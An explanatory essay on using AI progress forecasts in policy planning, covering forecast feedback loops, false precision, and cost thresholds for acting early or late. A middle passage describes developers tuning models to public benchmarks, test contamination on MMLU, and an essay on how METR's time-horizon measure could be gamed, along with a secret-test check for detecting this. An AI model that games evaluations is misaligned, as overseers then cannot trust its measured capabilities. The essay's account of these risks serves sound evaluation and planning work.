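Suppose a forecaster predicts a yearly gain of f on a capability index, and the actual gain depends on f because people react to the forecast. Each year she predicts the previous year's actual gain.

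| How people react | Actual gain | Successive forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors spend more | 10 + 0.4f | 20, 18, 17.2, 16.9 | Settles at 16.7 |
| Regulators restrict training | 24 − 0.6f | 20, 12, 16.8, 13.9 | Settles at 15 |
| Regulators react more strongly | 33 − 1.2f | 20, 9, 22.2, 6.4 | Swings keep growing |

In the last row, high forecasts lead to tight rules, which slow progress. Forecasts then fall, rules loosen, and progress speeds up. Better statistics wouldn't stop these swings unless the forecaster accounted for how people react to the forecast. A stable forecast isn't necessarily good news. In the first row, the forecast settles at exactly the right value, but progress is faster than it would have been if investors had ignored the forecast.

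Moore's law began as an observation about how many components fit on a chip and became a forecast that people organised their work around. Sarma and colleagues recount that the American semiconductor industry used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the curve.

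In AI, the strongest evidence is of companies adjusting models to tests. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick to LM Arena, where people vote between models' answers, and it differed substantially from the version Meta released. Sarma and colleagues also cite a study in which GPT-4 could guess missing answer options on MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests that the test may have been in its training data. iDNES.cz reports that some Google employees doubt whether Gemini 4 Argon is as good in use as its benchmark scores suggest, particularly at coding. Their doubts are weaker evidence than the Meta case, because a model can disappoint users for reasons other than tuning to tests.

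*How to game the METR plot* argues that developers could game METR's time horizons. METR had published descriptions of many of its tasks, and only 14 of the tasks behind the chart took people between about 1.5 and 3.5 hours. Many were cybersecurity challenges or machine-learning problems, so a developer could buy or generate similar training data. The essay shows that this would be easy, but it does not show that anyone did it to raise a time horizon. Developers also have good commercial reasons to train on coding and cybersecurity, whatever METR measures.

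The effects on investment and regulation are harder to establish. Sarma and colleagues think that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, and that pessimistic ones may lead to complacency. This is plausible, but investors also see the AI models and the companies' revenue, and would probably have spent heavily without any published timeline. Kahn reports that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, but no effect on the pace of AI research has been documented.

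Company targets have a similar problem. In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026, and that month it said it had met the goal by its own measurements. The public deadline may have led the company to work harder on the project or to interpret the goal generously. A planner shouldn't count such a result as independent confirmation of her trend.

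A planner can check whether models are being trained toward public tests by comparing their gains on those tests with their gains on secret tests of the same skills. If public scores rise by 20 points and secret ones by five, she should base her forecast on the secret tests. Announcing her triggers can also change how companies behave. If they know that a score of 175 will lead to closer inspection, they have a reason to delay publishing it, so she should confirm her triggers with at least one test whose questions they can't see.

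### False precision

More frequent updates don't always contain more information. If frontier AI models appear every three months and the tool publishes a new date every month, two out of three updates include no new frontier model. The date may still move because of a late result for an older model or a change in the software, and readers can easily mistake that movement for news about AI.

When a new model does appear, measurement noise also moves the milestone date. With an error of 0.5 doublings and a long-run gain of 0.42 in the planner's filter, noise typically shifts her estimate of the current level by about 0.2 doublings and the milestone date by about four weeks, before counting any change she makes to the growth rate. If a tool reports "14 February 2029" one quarter and "11 March 2029" the next, the difference is about the size of typical noise and gives her no useful information.

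Surveys have much larger errors that aren't visible in their results. In a large survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. Their median for full automation of labour was 2116, although one might expect the two dates to be close. Rewording the same question moved the answers by 10 to 15 years. Averaging thousands of answers gives a precise median for one wording, but doesn't reduce the difference between wordings.

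The planner can avoid some of this by rounding forecast dates. In 2025, *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max* quoted Kokotajlo giving his date as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". This conveys what he knew better than a month and year would, and his later revisions show why he was right to be vague. The planner could round dates more than two years ahead to the nearest half-year, always with a range.

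A planner can update the forecast often as long as she makes expensive decisions less often. Suppose her agency is halfway through a $40 million testing programme, with $20 million spent, and cancels it after one reassuring update. A year later it starts again from scratch, which costs the full $40 million plus $10 million to replace the staff it lost. The total is $70 million, and the programme is ready much later. Sarma and colleagues warn that an organisation that keeps changing course may also fall behind steadier rivals.

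### Acting too early or too late

The next table compares starting the programme now with waiting a year. The programme would need to be ready when the milestone is reached. The costs, again invented, are in millions of dollars and include damage from dangerous models the agency fails to catch.

| | Milestone by the end of 2028 | Milestone later |
|---|---|---|
| Start now | 40 | 40 |
| Wait a year | 120 | 10 |

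If p is the probability that the milestone comes by the end of 2028, waiting costs 120p + 10(1 − p) on average, which is more than 40 when p exceeds 27%. Raising the estimate from 26% to 28% therefore changes the recommended decision, although no forecast of AI milestones is accurate to two percentage points.

The estimates of harm deserve at least as much attention as the probability. If the harm from being late were 200 instead of 120, the agency should start now at any probability above 16%. If the harm from starting too early were 80, because the new rules discourage useful research, the threshold would rise to 47%. Planners may underestimate the harm from acting too early, which is easy to overlook. Officials who accept the same forecast can also reach different decisions because they weigh the two harms differently.

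When the range of plausible probabilities includes the threshold, the agency should look for a cheaper step before refining its forecast. It might spend $5 million now on designing the programme and recruiting its senior staff, which would shorten the time needed to build the rest. This step is worth taking if it reduces the cost of being late by more than $5 million divided by the probability, or $25 million at a probability of 20%.

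Some sceptics would rather ignore trends altogether. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that 50% success is a low bar, that nobody knows whether the curves will continue, and that recent techniques probably work best in areas like coding and mathematics. These are good reasons to doubt a forecast date that is years away, but they don't justify assuming that AI will stay as it is.

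A plan that leaves out AI progress also contains a forecast. At the planner's rate, the time horizon would double about 14 times in five years. Even at a quarter of that rate, AI would then handle tasks about 11 times as long as it can today. A five-year plan designed around today's systems therefore assumes that progress will slow by much more than three quarters, or that longer tasks won't matter to the organisation.

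Such assumptions have a poor record. Erdil points to a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could and couldn't do. The table leaves out question answering, programming, mathematics and image generation, which had become some of AI's best-known abilities by 2025. Erdil also criticises the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. He thinks the estimate is reasonable for a slightly better version of existing language models, but that it ignores tasks AI can't yet do.

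For those tasks, Erdil prefers to start from the human brain. He assumes that finding algorithms as good as the brain's will take between the amount of computing already used on AI and 10⁴⁵ operations, roughly the most that evolution could have used. He treats every factor of ten in that range as equally likely to be enough. If people have already used 10³⁰ operations, 15 factors of ten remain. A thousandfold increase by 2030 covers three of them, which gives a 20% chance of success, and he halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the method. That estimate depends entirely on treating the factors of ten as equally likely, and no data support that choice. But ignoring the possibility means giving it a probability of zero, which is harder to defend.

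The agency can apply the same reasoning to its table. If it waits, it is acting as if the milestone has less than a 27% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. The director should include that threshold in the written decision and explain why she believes the chance is lower, just as she would have to justify the cost of starting now.
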